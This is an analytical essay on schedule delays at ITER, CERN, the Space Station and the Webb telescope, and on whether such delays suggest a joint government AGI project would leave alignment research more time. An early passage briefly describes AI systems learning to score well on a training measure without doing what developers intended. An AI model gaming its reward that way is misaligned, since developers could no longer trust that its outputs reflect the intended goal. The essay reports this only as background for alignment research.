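# Schedule delays in large international science projects as evidence on the pace of a joint AI project

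## The four projects and the argument about a joint AI project

Large international science projects are machines and laboratories that several governments build together, usually because none of them wants to bear the whole cost. Four of the best known are ITER, an experimental fusion reactor; CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics; the International Space Station; and the James Webb Space Telescope. The station, the telescope and CERN's largest accelerator all went into service years after their first target dates, and ITER is still unfinished. Schedule slippage is the usual name for the gap between the date planners once set for a milestone and the date the project reached it or now expects to.

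People have since used this record of delays as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Several researchers have proposed that governments jointly build the most capable AI systems instead of leaving the work to competing companies. Some supporters hope a joint project would move slowly enough to give alignment research more time. Other people, with the same delays in mind, expect it to be bureaucratic and ineffective.

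Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure. A system can learn to score well without doing what the developers wanted, much as a child told to make the bedroom look tidy might push everything under the bed. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent and detect such failures.

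### Four projects that differ in kind

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, is meant to show that a fusion reaction can release several times the heating power put into it. It has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. An international body, the ITER Organization, owns the reactor and will operate it, and a council of the members' representatives makes the major decisions. The members pay mostly through in-kind contributions, meaning finished components or services delivered in place of money. South Korea, for instance, had its own companies make sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and shipped them to France. The European Union, as host, bears the largest share of the cost.

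CERN is a permanent laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, created by a treaty among European governments in 1954. It has built and owns a series of accelerators, the largest of which is the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around. Its Council, on which each member state has one vote, sets the programme and the budget, and member states pay into the budget according to their national income. These are cash contributions, meaning that the money goes to a central organisation, which chooses the suppliers and manages the contracts. CERN has operated accelerators for decades, though its schedule had the Large Hadron Collider stopping in mid-2026 for an upgrade lasting several years.

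The International Space Station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit, where crews have lived continuously since November 2000. NASA, Russia's Roscosmos, the European Space Agency, Japan's JAXA and the Canadian Space Agency run it together. Each partner owns and pays for the parts it supplied, and the partners share the common running costs, often by trading services. An agreement among their governments gives NASA the leading role in management, but the agencies try to settle joint questions by consensus.

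The James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, has been returning scientific data since 2022. NASA managed the project, the US Congress approved most of the funding, and an American company, Northrop Grumman, led the construction. The European Space Agency supplied the launch rocket, one instrument and part of another. Canada supplied the guidance sensor and an instrument that shares its housing. European and Canadian astronomers get a share of the observing time in return, but their governments had no vote on NASA's budget or schedule.

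The four projects, then, differ too much to be treated as examples of the same thing. Webb's delays were not caused by a vote among seven governments. CERN has many more member states than ITER has members, yet it buys most of its accelerator hardware from a single budget, as a company would. All four projects needed things that nobody had built or operated before. That novelty alone could make a project late, so the influence of governance is hard to see.

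### What a joint AI project would be

A joint AI project is a proposed project in which several governments together build, or oversee the building of, the most capable AI systems. Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no settled definition. The philosopher William MacAskill sets the bar high in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*: AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and more cheaply than they can. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

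Three proposals come up most often.

- The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, set out, would be the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban large training runs everywhere else.
- A "CERN for AI", as Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase, would pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort that in time became the leading developer.
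- MacAskill's Intelsat-style project, which appeared in January 2026 as part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), would be a US-led coalition on the pattern of Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network.

The projects' labels are a weaker guide to their design than they seem. Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, acknowledges that his definition leaves open which countries would join, whether the body would be a government agency or a non-profit organisation, how it would make decisions, and whether it would replace private development or operate alongside it. He names ITER and the Space Station as other possible analogies. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention CERN and ITER, but as examples of keeping control of a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place, not to illustrate pace. MacAskill's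 project would resemble neither CERN nor ITER. It would hire one or more companies to do the development, so the engineers who train the models might be much the same people as before.

All three proposals would let a project go slowly on purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium first match existing models with versions it could prove safe, and only then extend them. If the proof failed, the consortium would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Brundage argues that a single project far ahead of all others could take its time over safety when it needed to, which companies in close competition cannot easily do. MacAskill wants "breathing space" and thinks the ability to pause development, even for a few months, would be very valuable.

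Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said that reaching AGI through a careful joint effort might take a decade or even two longer. He was speaking to the journalist Cleo Abram in an interview that Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* dates to early April 2026, when he was still the company's chief executive. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* quotes him as saying that in his ideal world, the best scientists would take the last steps towards AGI together in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and would understand each step as they went. He thought the wait was justified because so much was at stake. His figure is a guess about how long careful science takes and does not depend on CERN's accelerators having been late.

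Hassabis doesn't expect to get this. At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause if all the other big companies were willing. He said he thought so, but that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use without the rest of the world (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In April he told Fortune (2026) that more international coordination was needed but that present geopolitics made it very hard. His later requests were more modest. In July, Semafor reported, he called for a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and possibly a slowdown coordinated among the leading laboratories. By August he had stepped down as chief executive and was pressing for an independent organisation to test frontier models, whose eventual international role he compared to that of the International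 Atomic Energy Agency, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

A testing body like that isn't a joint AI project, because the companies would still build the systems. MacAskill draws the same line between his proposal and a standards agency. The distinction matters because governments can slow AI down without a joint project. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists "collaborating on a joint AI megaproject" and "changing the overall pace of AI progress" as separate things governments could do by controlling the supply of computing power.

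### The argument in four premises

The appeal to the science projects claims something different from all this. It says that a joint AI project would be slow whether or not anyone chose to slow it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Multinational science projects run late.
2. Multinational governance causes a substantial part of the lateness.
3. The same causes would act on a joint AI project.
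4. The resulting delay would be usable time for alignment research.

If all four hold, a joint AI project would give alignment researchers extra time to work before the most capable systems exist, as a by-product of the way governments work together. It can be reasonable to welcome a delay that nobody planned. When shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory were holding AI back, Hassabis said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". The argument is that committees would cause a similarly useful delay.

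Of the four claims, the claim that these projects run late is the easiest to check, since it mostly takes a comparison of dates. The claim about governance is much harder to check because a late task may not delay the whole project. That depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest finish date. For example, suppose a roast needs two hours in the oven and twenty minutes to rest, while the peas need five minutes on the stove. The roast is on the critical path, so if the cook puts it in ten minutes late, dinner is ten minutes late. The peas are not, so if the cook plans to boil them an hour early and starts half an hour late, dinner is still on time.

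The same goes for a reactor or a space station. When a partner government delivers a component a year late, that delays the whole project only if the component was on the critical path. If engineers elsewhere needed two more years to make another part work, and the component could have waited that long, the late delivery didn't delay the project. So a list of slow committees and late deliveries doesn't establish that governance made the project late. We also have to know what else was holding it up at the time.

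Whether the same causes would delay a joint AI project depends a good deal on how the project is designed. MacAskill's draft treaty would let members contribute money, services or products, so the project could be funded either as ITER is or as CERN is. But his Forethought series proposes to give countries other than the United States influence over only a small number of decisions, and one stated reason is to make bureaucracy less likely to slow the project. If that worked, the project would avoid the delays that the argument depends on, and it would go slowly only if that were a deliberate decision.

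The two camps disagree about the remaining claim, that the delay would be usable. Critics who call a joint AI project bureaucratic and ineffective accept that multinational projects run late, that shared governance is part of the reason, and that a joint AI project would too. Their complaint depends on those claims as much as the hope for useful delay does. But they deny that the lost time would help alignment research. They see it as institutional drag, meaning delay from approvals, bargaining or idle waiting that does nothing to improve the result.

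For example, the owners of a block of flats might choose a roofer to fix a leak and agree a price, then wait six weeks because one of them hasn't signed. The wait doesn't improve the repair. If they had spent those six weeks on a survey that found rotten beams, the job would have been just as late, but the delay would have been useful.

Usable time is the part of a delay in which alignment research can advance further than it would have without the delay. If a school postpones an exam by two weeks, a student who has her books at home gains two weeks of study, but a student whose books are locked in the school until the morning of the exam gains nothing. In the AI case, the books are roughly what alignment researchers need to make progress, such as access to capable models and the computing power to run experiments on them.

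A delay can be institutional drag and still provide usable time, though both sides tend to treat the two as opposites. Two governments might argue pointlessly for a year about a data centre while alignment researchers elsewhere get a year's work done. The critic therefore can't conclude that a delay was useless just because it was bureaucratic, but the supporter can't assume that anybody was working while the governments argued.

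Some of the strongest reasons for doubt come from people who want a joint project. MacAskill's main hesitations about his own proposal include bureaucracy and worse decision-making, and he has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could make it inefficient, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. This is a problem for the hopeful version of the argument, because a consortium that slowed AI development and alignment research by the same proportion would reach the dangerous stage later but no better prepared. Hassabis, who wished for another decade or two, said in the same interview that developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have tried them, which a closed laboratory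 doesn't allow.

Schedule slippage also differs from the time that alignment research stands to gain. Let P be the date in the joint project's plan, A the date on which it actually finishes a system of some given capability, and C the date on which competing companies would have built an equal one had there been no joint project. Slippage is A − P, while alignment research gains at most A − C. Suppose the plan was for 2032 and the project finished in 2036, four years late. If the companies would have finished in 2034, researchers gained at most two years. If the companies would have needed until 2037, the joint project still produced the system a year earlier than they would have. The history of fusion reactors and space telescopes can provide evidence about A − P, but not about C.

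If the companies carry on, the world gets such a system as soon as either they or the joint project build one, so a late project gains nobody any time unless it has drawn enough people and chips away from the companies to slow them too. The proposals all try to deal with this. Hausenloy and colleagues and MacAskill would ban large training runs outside the project, while Brundage relies on a lead so big that other developers couldn't catch up by cutting corners.

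## How schedule slippage is measured, and what rebaselining hides

Once a project has replaced its plan several times, its slippage can be stated in more than one way. *Fusion nucléaire* (2026), in Techniques de l'Ingénieur, put ITER's delay at eight years. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, put it at about eighteen. In July 2026, ITER (2026) announced that it had installed the sixth of nine modules of the reactor's core almost six months ahead of schedule.

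All three figures are defensible. The French magazine counted from the 2016 plan, the Turkish newspaper from the earliest plan, and ITER from the plan it drew up in 2024.

Each of those plans was a baseline, the approved plan of scope, cost and dates against which managers measure a project's performance. Rebaselining means replacing the baseline with a new one and measuring from the new dates. This is sensible, because managers can't run a building site by dates that everyone knows to be impossible, and ITER's annual report for 2023 called the 2016 baseline "no longer workable". But once the new plan is in force, the routine figures no longer include the old delay.

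### Working out ITER's slip

Each ITER plan has its own set of dates. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives the dates from the original, 2010 and 2016 plans. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Becoulet, compares the 2016 and 2024 plans in *The ITER project progress* (2025).

| Plan | First operation of the reactor | Full magnetic energy | Deuterium-tritium operation |
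|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | – | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | – | March 2027 |
| 2016 | End of 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

Deuterium and tritium are heavy forms of hydrogen, and ITER needs a mixture of them to produce the large release of energy it was built to demonstrate. The last column is therefore the most useful for measuring delay. In December 2026, Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) still gave 2034 as the date for research and 2039 as the date for deuterium-tritium experiments.

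There are several ways to turn such dates into a measure of lateness:

- Absolute slip is F − P, where P is the baseline date and F is the date reached or now forecast.
- Slip as a share of planned duration is (F − P) / (P − T), where T is the date on which the plan began.
- Slip rate is (F₂ − F₁) / (t₂ − t₁), where F₁ is the forecast that officials made at time t₁ and F₂ the forecast they made at time t₂. It gives the years of slip per calendar year.

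The absolute slip in deuterium-tritium operation is about twelve years measured from the 2010 plan, four years from the 2016 plan, and zero from the 2024 plan.

The 2010 plan allowed a little under 17 years, so a twelve-year slip is about 70% of the planned duration. The 2016 plan allowed about 19 years, and its four-year slip is about 20%. Shares are the fairer way to compare projects of different lengths. If a joint AI project with a six-year plan overran by the same share as ITER has since 2010, it would be about four years late, not twelve. (Whether ITER's share tells us anything about AI is a separate matter.)

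At a slip rate of 1, the finish date moves back a year every year, so the project gets no closer to finishing. ITER's date for deuterium-tritium operation moved back about eight years between 2010 and 2016, a rate of about 1.3. The time remaining grew from just under 17 years in July 2010 to about 19 years after the Council approved the new schedule in 2016. Between 2016 and 2024 the date moved back another four years, a rate of 0.5, and the time remaining fell to 15 years, about two years less than it had been fourteen years earlier.

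If a project has R years left and its slip rate stays at r, it will need R / (1 − r) years to finish. With 15 years left in 2024 and a rate of 0.5, ITER would need 30, which puts deuterium-tritium operation in 2054. Two intervals are far too few to make that a forecast, and the second was much better than the first. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 0.2, ITER would need a little under 19 years.

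ITER's official date hasn't moved since 2024, but that isn't strong evidence that the current rate of slippage is zero, because an official date moves only when somebody proposes or approves a new plan. The 2016 dates also stood for years and then moved all at once. In October 2023, while the 2016 baseline was still official, the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said that ITER was not going to achieve first plasma in 2025.

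### Milestones that change their meaning

The first operating milestone in ITER's 2016 plan was "first plasma". Plasma is the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place. The milestone was meant to be a brief test at a current of 100 kiloamperes, after which engineers would resume installing components. Becoulet says the plan aimed to reach "any symbolic plasma experiment" as quickly as possible, even though some key components would not be available by then.

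The corresponding milestone in the 2024 plan is the "start of research operation". According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, this means operation at 15 megaamperes, 150 times the current of the earlier test, and requires engineers to first install components that the earlier test didn't need. The plan then schedules 27 months of research. ITER says the two milestones are not directly comparable.

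If a new plan starts operation later but with a more complete facility, the delay to first operation can overstate the delay to the main work. Between ITER's two plans, first operation moved back nine years, while full magnetic energy moved back three and deuterium-tritium operation four. Techniques de l'Ingénieur gives a delay of eight years, taking 2033 as the earliest date for first plasma. That is a fair count for that milestone but a poor guide to how much later the main research will happen.

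Even deuterium-tritium operation may not mean quite the same thing in both plans. The 2024 plan divides it into phases, and the first phase limits the reactor's neutron exposure to about a hundredth of what it is meant to receive over its lifetime.

A project can also meet its deadline by doing less. The milestone for a joint AI project would therefore have to be a system with a stated capability. Otherwise the governments could finish on time by training a weaker model, or by announcing a "first training run" as symbolic as ITER's first plasma.

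The measured delay of the other projects also depends on the choice of milestone. In January 1984 President Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade. The first module reached orbit in 1998 and the first long-term crew in November 2000, and a table in the National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) shows launches running until 2011. The station was about five, seven or seventeen years late, depending on which milestone counts as completion. The station had also changed, since Reagan's plan hadn't included Russia.

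In 1996, CERN's Council decided to build the Large Hadron Collider in a single stage, to start in 2005. Protons first circulated in September 2008, but the high-energy research programme began only in March 2010, so the collider was three or five years late, depending on which event is counted as the start. Its High-Luminosity upgrade, which will increase the number of collisions, was due in 2026 when CERN broke ground on it in 2018, and is now due in 2030.

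The Webb telescope launched in December 2021, but the length of its delay depends on which planned launch date is used. The National Research Council's 2010 table lists 2014, which makes the telescope seven years late. Astronomers planning it in the 1990s had aimed for 2007, which makes it fourteen years late.

### Ahead of schedule and years late

ITER's claim to be ahead of schedule rests partly on the schedule performance index. As ITER (2026) explains in its July news digest, managers assign a planned value to every activity, such as installing a component, and count that value as earned when the work is done. The index is the value earned so far divided by the value planned in the baseline for the same period. If managers planned €100 million worth of work by the end of June and crews did €103 million worth, the index is 1.03. An index of 1.00 or above means the project is on or ahead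 of schedule.

ITER began tracking its work against a new baseline, the 2024 plan, in January 2024. This measure leaves out the years lost under the 2010 and 2016 plans because the new baseline already includes those delays. Under the 2010 plan, deuterium-tritium operation would have begun in March 2027. Crews now hope to be installing the last pieces of the reactor's core that spring, and they are ahead of schedule under the 2024 plan.

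The ITER Council reported in November 2025 that the index had been above 1.0 for both 2024 and 2025, meaning that the project was "somewhat ahead of schedule" (ITER, 2025). After its June 2026 meeting, the Council expressed appreciation for the project's performance under the 2024 baseline but gave no value for the index (ITER, 2026). According to the news digest a month later, the index had stayed "well above 1.0" since January 2024, and the project had achieved 192 major milestones by the end of June, against 188 planned. That is about 2% more than planned, but the index isn't a simple count of milestones, because it gives more weight to activities with a higher planned value.

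These statements are not fully consistent. In February 2025 Becoulet gave the index for 2024 as 0.99. That is trivially different from 1.0, and ITER may have revised the figure later, but it is hard to reconcile with "well above 1.0". The plan was still a proposal for most of 2024. That November, according to ITER (2024), the Council endorsed the overall approach and asked for more work on risks and costs, but still praised the project for keeping to the proposed schedule all year.

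The installation of ITER's seventh tokamak module is better evidence of progress than the index. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that crews lowered the module into place on 25 and 26 November, and that the trade publication NucNet puts the project about six months ahead of the 2024 baseline. ITER's *Tokamak assembly* gave the beginning of December as the planned date for the lift. It describes the module as on the critical path, because the next module couldn't enter the assembly tool until this one had left. Time gained on this step can therefore bring the finish forward.

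A project that is ahead of schedule can still slip. When ITER had four modules in place, Techniques de l'Ingénieur reported that it aimed to install all nine by the end of 2026. By late July, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that the last module would be installed around mid-2027, and in November the manager of the assembly programme expected it by early spring. If Techniques de l'Ingénieur had the target right, the crews have missed it by a few months while staying ahead of the baseline. A baseline usually includes some slack, and little of it has been used up when the baseline is new.

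Good early years under a new plan have misled the Council before, so there is reason to be cautious about these figures. When the Council approved the 2016 baseline, it pointed out that the project had met all 19 of its milestones for that year, on time and on budget, and called this "a positive indicator" that ITER could keep to the new schedule, but ITER fell behind it. The monitoring is now much more thorough, with 21 indicators every month, and six months gained on the critical path is better evidence than 19 milestones.

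The index also ends at exactly 1 however late a project finishes, because a finished project has earned all of its planned value. Suppose managers plan €100 million of work over ten years and the work takes fifteen. The index may be 0.7 in the tenth year, but it reaches 1 in the fifteenth, when the project has earned the full €100 million. An index that averages over all activities can also be 1 or higher while the critical path is running late, if easy work is running early.

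Many delays appear only when people put the parts together. One study that the National Research Council reviewed found that the schedules of NASA's science missions grew by the highest percentage after integration and testing began. Another study found that costs also grew late, from an average of 7% over estimates at the critical design review, which is supposed to settle the design, to 28% over by launch. ITER is only partway through assembly. Once the nine modules are in the pit, crews still have to align the sectors and weld them into a single sealed chamber.

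### How the starting estimate changes the answer

When the National Research Council studied why NASA's missions cost more than expected, it faced the same problem of where to start counting. Average cost growth ranged from 23% to 77% across the studies it compared, and average schedule growth ranged from 22% in a study of 40 missions to 56% in a study of 25.

The results varied partly because the studies covered different missions and partly because they used different starting estimates. The 77% figure is a median from a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress. The report measured growth from a mission's first appearance as a line in the budget that NASA sent to Congress. A later NASA study, which found 23%, measured it from the start of preliminary design, when engineers know more about what they are building. In general, the earlier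 the starting estimate, the more growth a study will find.

The Chandra X-ray telescope is an extreme case. One study put its cost growth at 5%, another at minus 2%, and the General Accounting Office at 194%. The 194% figure covers the period from the start of the project to 1992, after which NASA scaled the telescope down. The two lower figures come from later stages of the project. Credible figures can therefore be used to present Chandra as either a well-run or a badly run project.

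Dates have the same problem. NASA's Gravity Probe B, a satellite that tested Einstein's theory of gravity, launched in 2004 after 40 years of continuous development. The study of 40 missions dated the start of the satellite's development to fiscal year 1994. That may be reasonable for judging the managers of the final decade, but it leaves out three-quarters of the development time.

Delays measured from an early starting point are the relevant ones for predicting a joint AI project, because the proposals for such a project have no approved design, budget or list of members. They are at the stage of a space mission that has not yet appeared in a budget, so a record that starts from a mature design will understate the likely delays. ITER's record since 2024, for example, shows how well an organisation can follow a plan it wrote after more than a decade of construction, with most of the components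 already made.

Measuring from an early starting point doesn't justify assuming the worst case, though. Among the 40 missions, eleven accounted for about 80% of the total cost growth, and nearly half stayed within 15% of their estimates. Famous delays come disproportionately from the worst-performing projects. Some projects also keep their dates by spending more. Launch windows to Mars open only every 780 days, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and the Mars Exploration Rovers had significant cost growth with little or no schedule growth. Governments in a joint AI project might also spend more to keep the date if they cared enough about it.

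### Forecasts and bids

So far we have assumed that planners expected to finish by the planned date P, but they may have proposed a date earlier than they expected, to win funding. A government finds it easier to approve an eight-year reactor project than a fifteen-year one, and the people asking for the money know this.

Let H be the date that a well-informed and disinterested planner would have given at the start. Then slippage has two parts:

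A − P = (A − H) + (H − P)

A − H is the delay that arose after the start, from broken parts, late deliveries, slow decisions or bad luck. H − P is the optimism in the plan. Suppose a builder promises a kitchen in six weeks to win the job, when any other builder could see that it would take ten, and finishes in eleven. The kitchen is five weeks late, with one week due to delay in the work and four due to the optimistic promise.

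There is good evidence that H − P was above zero for ITER's 2016 plan. Becoulet, ITER's chief scientist, includes "unrealistic plans" among the reasons for the new baseline. According to World Nuclear News, Barabaschi, the director-general, said that ITER would have missed the 2025 date even without the pandemic and the faults in its components. The 2023 annual report attributed the slippage to the pandemic and problems with components, and didn't mention the plan. Becoulet and Barabaschi are more convincing on this point because they were admitting something unflattering about their own organisation.

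NASA's record supports the same conclusion. The National Research Council lists overly optimistic initial estimates first among the most commonly identified causes of cost and schedule growth. That doesn't show whether the planners believed their own estimates. NASA chooses some missions from competing proposals, which gives the teams a reason to promise too much. But the missions that NASA headquarters assigns directly to its own centres also had significant cost growth, which suggests that competition between teams isn't the whole explanation. Estimates for the assigned missions may still have been kept low to win funding, because NASA has to persuade Congress to pay for them.

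Whether planners' optimism is sincere or tactical, the planned date is too early, and the eventual slippage overstates how much anything slowed the work down. A long run of missed dates can't show which kind of optimism was involved. ITER's date for deuterium-tritium operation has moved three times, always later, which is what we would expect in either case.

An unrealistic date can also create real delay. The National Research Council suggests that many missions hold their critical design review too early because the schedule calls for it. Problems with the immature design then turn up during integration, when changes are harder to make. In such a case, H − P partly causes A − H, and the two parts can't be cleanly separated.

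For a joint AI project, the distinction matters most when we ask what effect governance has. Multinational governance might slow the work, which would increase A − H. It might also make the first date more optimistic, because several governments have to approve the plan and an early date makes approval easier. That would increase H − P, so multinational projects would miss their first dates by more than national ones do, without taking any longer. Suppose governments announced a joint AI project for 2032, although its engineers privately expected 2035, and it finished in 2035. It would be recorded as three years late, but the slippage wouldn't have given alignment researchers any extra time.

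## Components in place of cash: ITER and CERN compared

What governments contribute partly determines whether shared governance slows the work itself, as well as making the first target dates too early. ITER's members deliver about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money, according to Nuclear Engineering International. CERN's member states contribute money, and CERN does the buying. Both organisations have had to get thousands of unusual parts from factories in many countries, so comparing them is a way to find out how much in-kind contributions delay a project.

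### How a part gets to ITER

A component of the reactor usually goes through six steps:

1. The members divide up the reactor. Europe's share is about 45.5% by value, and each of the other six has about 9.1%. To add up things as different as buildings and magnets, negotiators valued each one in ITER units of account, a currency that exists only for this purpose.
2. The ITER Organization signs a procurement arrangement with the member's domestic agency, the office through which that member supplies its share. The arrangement sets out the technical specifications and the management rules.
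3. The domestic agency invites bids, chooses a company and pays it from the member's own budget.
4. Engineers take the design through several reviews, ending with one that checks whether the factory is ready to start.
5. The company makes the part. Engineers test it at the factory, ship it to France and test it again on arrival.
6. The ITER Organization credits the member with the agreed value and installs the part.

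ITER describes the procurement arrangement as its own invention and says that each one takes months of joint work to prepare. For example, ITER's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01*, for plasma-measuring equipment that the United States supplies, covers even cooling pipes, maintenance tools and spare parts, and sorts the items into three quality classes. Some components also pass through several countries. For one set of magnets, six agencies supply the superconducting conductor and two run the production lines that wind it into coils.

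The ITER Organization is responsible for the assembled reactor but has no contract with the factories that make these parts. If a part is wrong, ITER's engineers must raise the problem with the domestic agency, which raises it with the company. Ina Backbier, a senior coordinator at ITER, said the organisation and the agencies worked as partners "without a typical client/supplier relationship".

### Who pays for a change

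Contributing components in place of cash works well enough as long as nobody needs to change the design. A project funded in cash can pay its supplier the difference for a more expensive part. If a member has promised to provide the part itself, the project can ask for the more expensive version, but the member may reasonably ask why it should pay for the change.

ITER's members have the same problem with larger sums. Suppose a change to a component would cost one domestic agency €10 million and save the project €50 million elsewhere, with the saving shared in proportion to members' contributions. The members together would be €40 million better off, but a member with a 9.1% share would pay €10 million and gain only about €4.6 million, so it has a reason to refuse. Europe, with 45.5%, would gain about €22.8 million for the same payment, so it has a reason to agree. In general, the project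 should make a change that costs c and saves b whenever b is greater than c, but a member with share s that pays the full cost benefits only if s × b is greater than c.

The other members can solve this by compensating the agency, but then they have to agree on whether the change is needed and what it costs. Robert Iotti, who chaired the ITER Council, said in Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015) that such disagreements had led to "interminable discussions" lasting months. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, an article from his first months as ITER's director-general, Bernard Bigot described an "almost endless to-and-fro" between the central organisation, the members and their suppliers. He said it had already cost tens of millions of euros.

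Even routine paperwork could take a long time. In the summer of 2013 the ITER Organization began updating the safety, quality control and other rules that applied to all its procurement arrangements, which numbered 99 by early 2014. It needed a separate amendment with each of the seven agencies. About a year later, according to ITER's *Aligning requirements for Procurement Arrangements*, four had signed, but Europe, India and the United States had not. In-kind supply doesn't explain all of that delay, because an ordinary company would also have to renegotiate its existing contracts, though it could offer its suppliers money to sign.

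In-kind supply also leaves the timing of each part to the government that pays for it. In 2014 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Department of Energy couldn't set a firm baseline for the American share, partly because its estimates were tied to an unreliable international schedule. That year the department asked Congress for $150 million for ITER, less than Congress had given the year before. One of its officials justified the smaller sum by the lack of a baseline schedule, but the director of the US ITER office told the same meeting that it would delay the schedule further, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

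By mid-2015, one of ITER's largest buildings, intended for making ring-shaped magnets up to 24 metres across, had stood unused for three and a half years because the contracts for its tools were late. This is as clear an example of institutional delay as any at ITER. But the idle time delayed the whole reactor only if the magnets were on the critical path, which is doubtful because crews later spent years repairing other components.

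### The Madia assessment and the reforms

The agreement that set up ITER requires a management assessment every two years. William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, led the one in 2013. In a summary that leaked to the *New Yorker*, his team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The team thought ITER's leadership was weak and its decision-making badly defined, and it criticised the central organisation for not treating the domestic agencies' success as necessary to its own. It made 11 recommendations, including appointing a new director-general and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half.

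The Council approved reforms in response to all of them in February 2014, in a decision that ITER (2014) called unanimous. But an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in a 2011 review, so the Council had known about them for more than two years. Iotti said the difference was that this time the Council took the criticism seriously.

Several of the faults had little to do with in-kind supply. Each member had a deputy director-general at ITER, who had the awkward dual role of running a large department and representing their government. Japan had the right to name the director-general as consolation for losing the competition to host the reactor. Osamu Motojima, who held the post at the time, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified people because of their nationality. Iotti disagreed, saying Motojima had always had the power to appoint them but had not always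 been willing to resist political pressure. Either way, governments can bargain over jobs just as easily in a project they fund with cash.

Bigot took over in March 2015 on condition that he had authority over the whole project. He set up an executive project board of himself and the heads of the seven agencies, which would meet at least monthly and settle most disputes on the spot. The rest would go to the Council, which had to decide quickly. He also formed joint teams of 20 to 50 people from the central organisation and the agencies to deal with technical problems. Also in March 2015, Pietro Barabaschi, who now runs ITER, became acting director of the European domestic agency and drew up a parallel plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*.

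The reform aimed most directly at in-kind supply was a central reserve fund that the director-general could spend on design changes. Members pay into it in proportion to their shares. In the earlier example, if the fund pays for a €10 million change, a member with a 9.1% share contributes €0.9 million and still gains €4.6 million, so it no longer has a reason to refuse. Iotti said the fund would let the director-general "make a decision and make it stick".

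The fund may have been too small for this. Bigot thought a reserve should be about 20% of fabrication costs, but he got "several percent" of the cost of the components. He also said it had been naive not to create one much earlier. He later said that management had improved, and Science|Business' *ITER chief* reported that he cited 32 milestones met on time. The US Department of Energy was more guarded. Its *U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016) recommended that the US stay in through fiscal year 2018, on condition of continued progress and further management reforms. Neither assessment measured decision latency, the time between needing a decision and getting one, so it is hard to tell how much faster decisions became.

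### What went wrong with the vacuum vessel

ITER's vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped steel chamber that will hold the plasma, is the best test of the argument against in-kind supply. It has nine sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. Each sector needs more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, and manufacturers have to keep to tolerances of a few millimetres.

The original agreement gave seven vacuum vessel sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. Bigot considered this a mistake. The two manufacturers used different techniques and tolerances, and each had to build its own mock-ups and prove its own methods. By 2015 it was too late and too expensive to start again with one manufacturer. In 2016 the partners moved two of the European sectors to South Korea, leaving Europe with five and South Korea with four, as World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*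 (2026) recounts.

The thermal shields are silver-coated steel panels between the vessel and the very cold magnets, which they protect from heat. Cold helium runs through pipes welded to the panels. Tests in late 2021 found a leak, Sözcü reported, and engineers then found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep. Chlorine left from the silvering process had slowly attacked the steel where bending and welding had stressed it.

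The vessel sectors had a different fault. Welding shrinkage had distorted them, so the edges that crews had to weld together were misaligned by up to two centimetres, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Crews lowered the first module, which combined a vessel sector with its thermal shields and two magnets, into the reactor pit in May 2022. ITER made the defects public that November (Dalton, 2024, *New Schedule For Delayed Fusion Project Sees Initial Operation In 2035*). In 2023 crews lifted the module out and took it apart. They rebuilt the edges of the sectors by adding metal and machining it to shape, and replaced the pipes on the shields. Press accounts of the length of pipe replaced range from about 11 to 23 kilometres.

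In April 2025 crews lowered another module into the pit, an operation that combined most of the challenges of assembly, according to ITER's *A “record performance” brings assembly back on track*. ITER again had one module in place, almost three years after the first attempt. Channel 24's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that repairs to other sectors continued until 2026 and describes the work on the edges as a three-year campaign.

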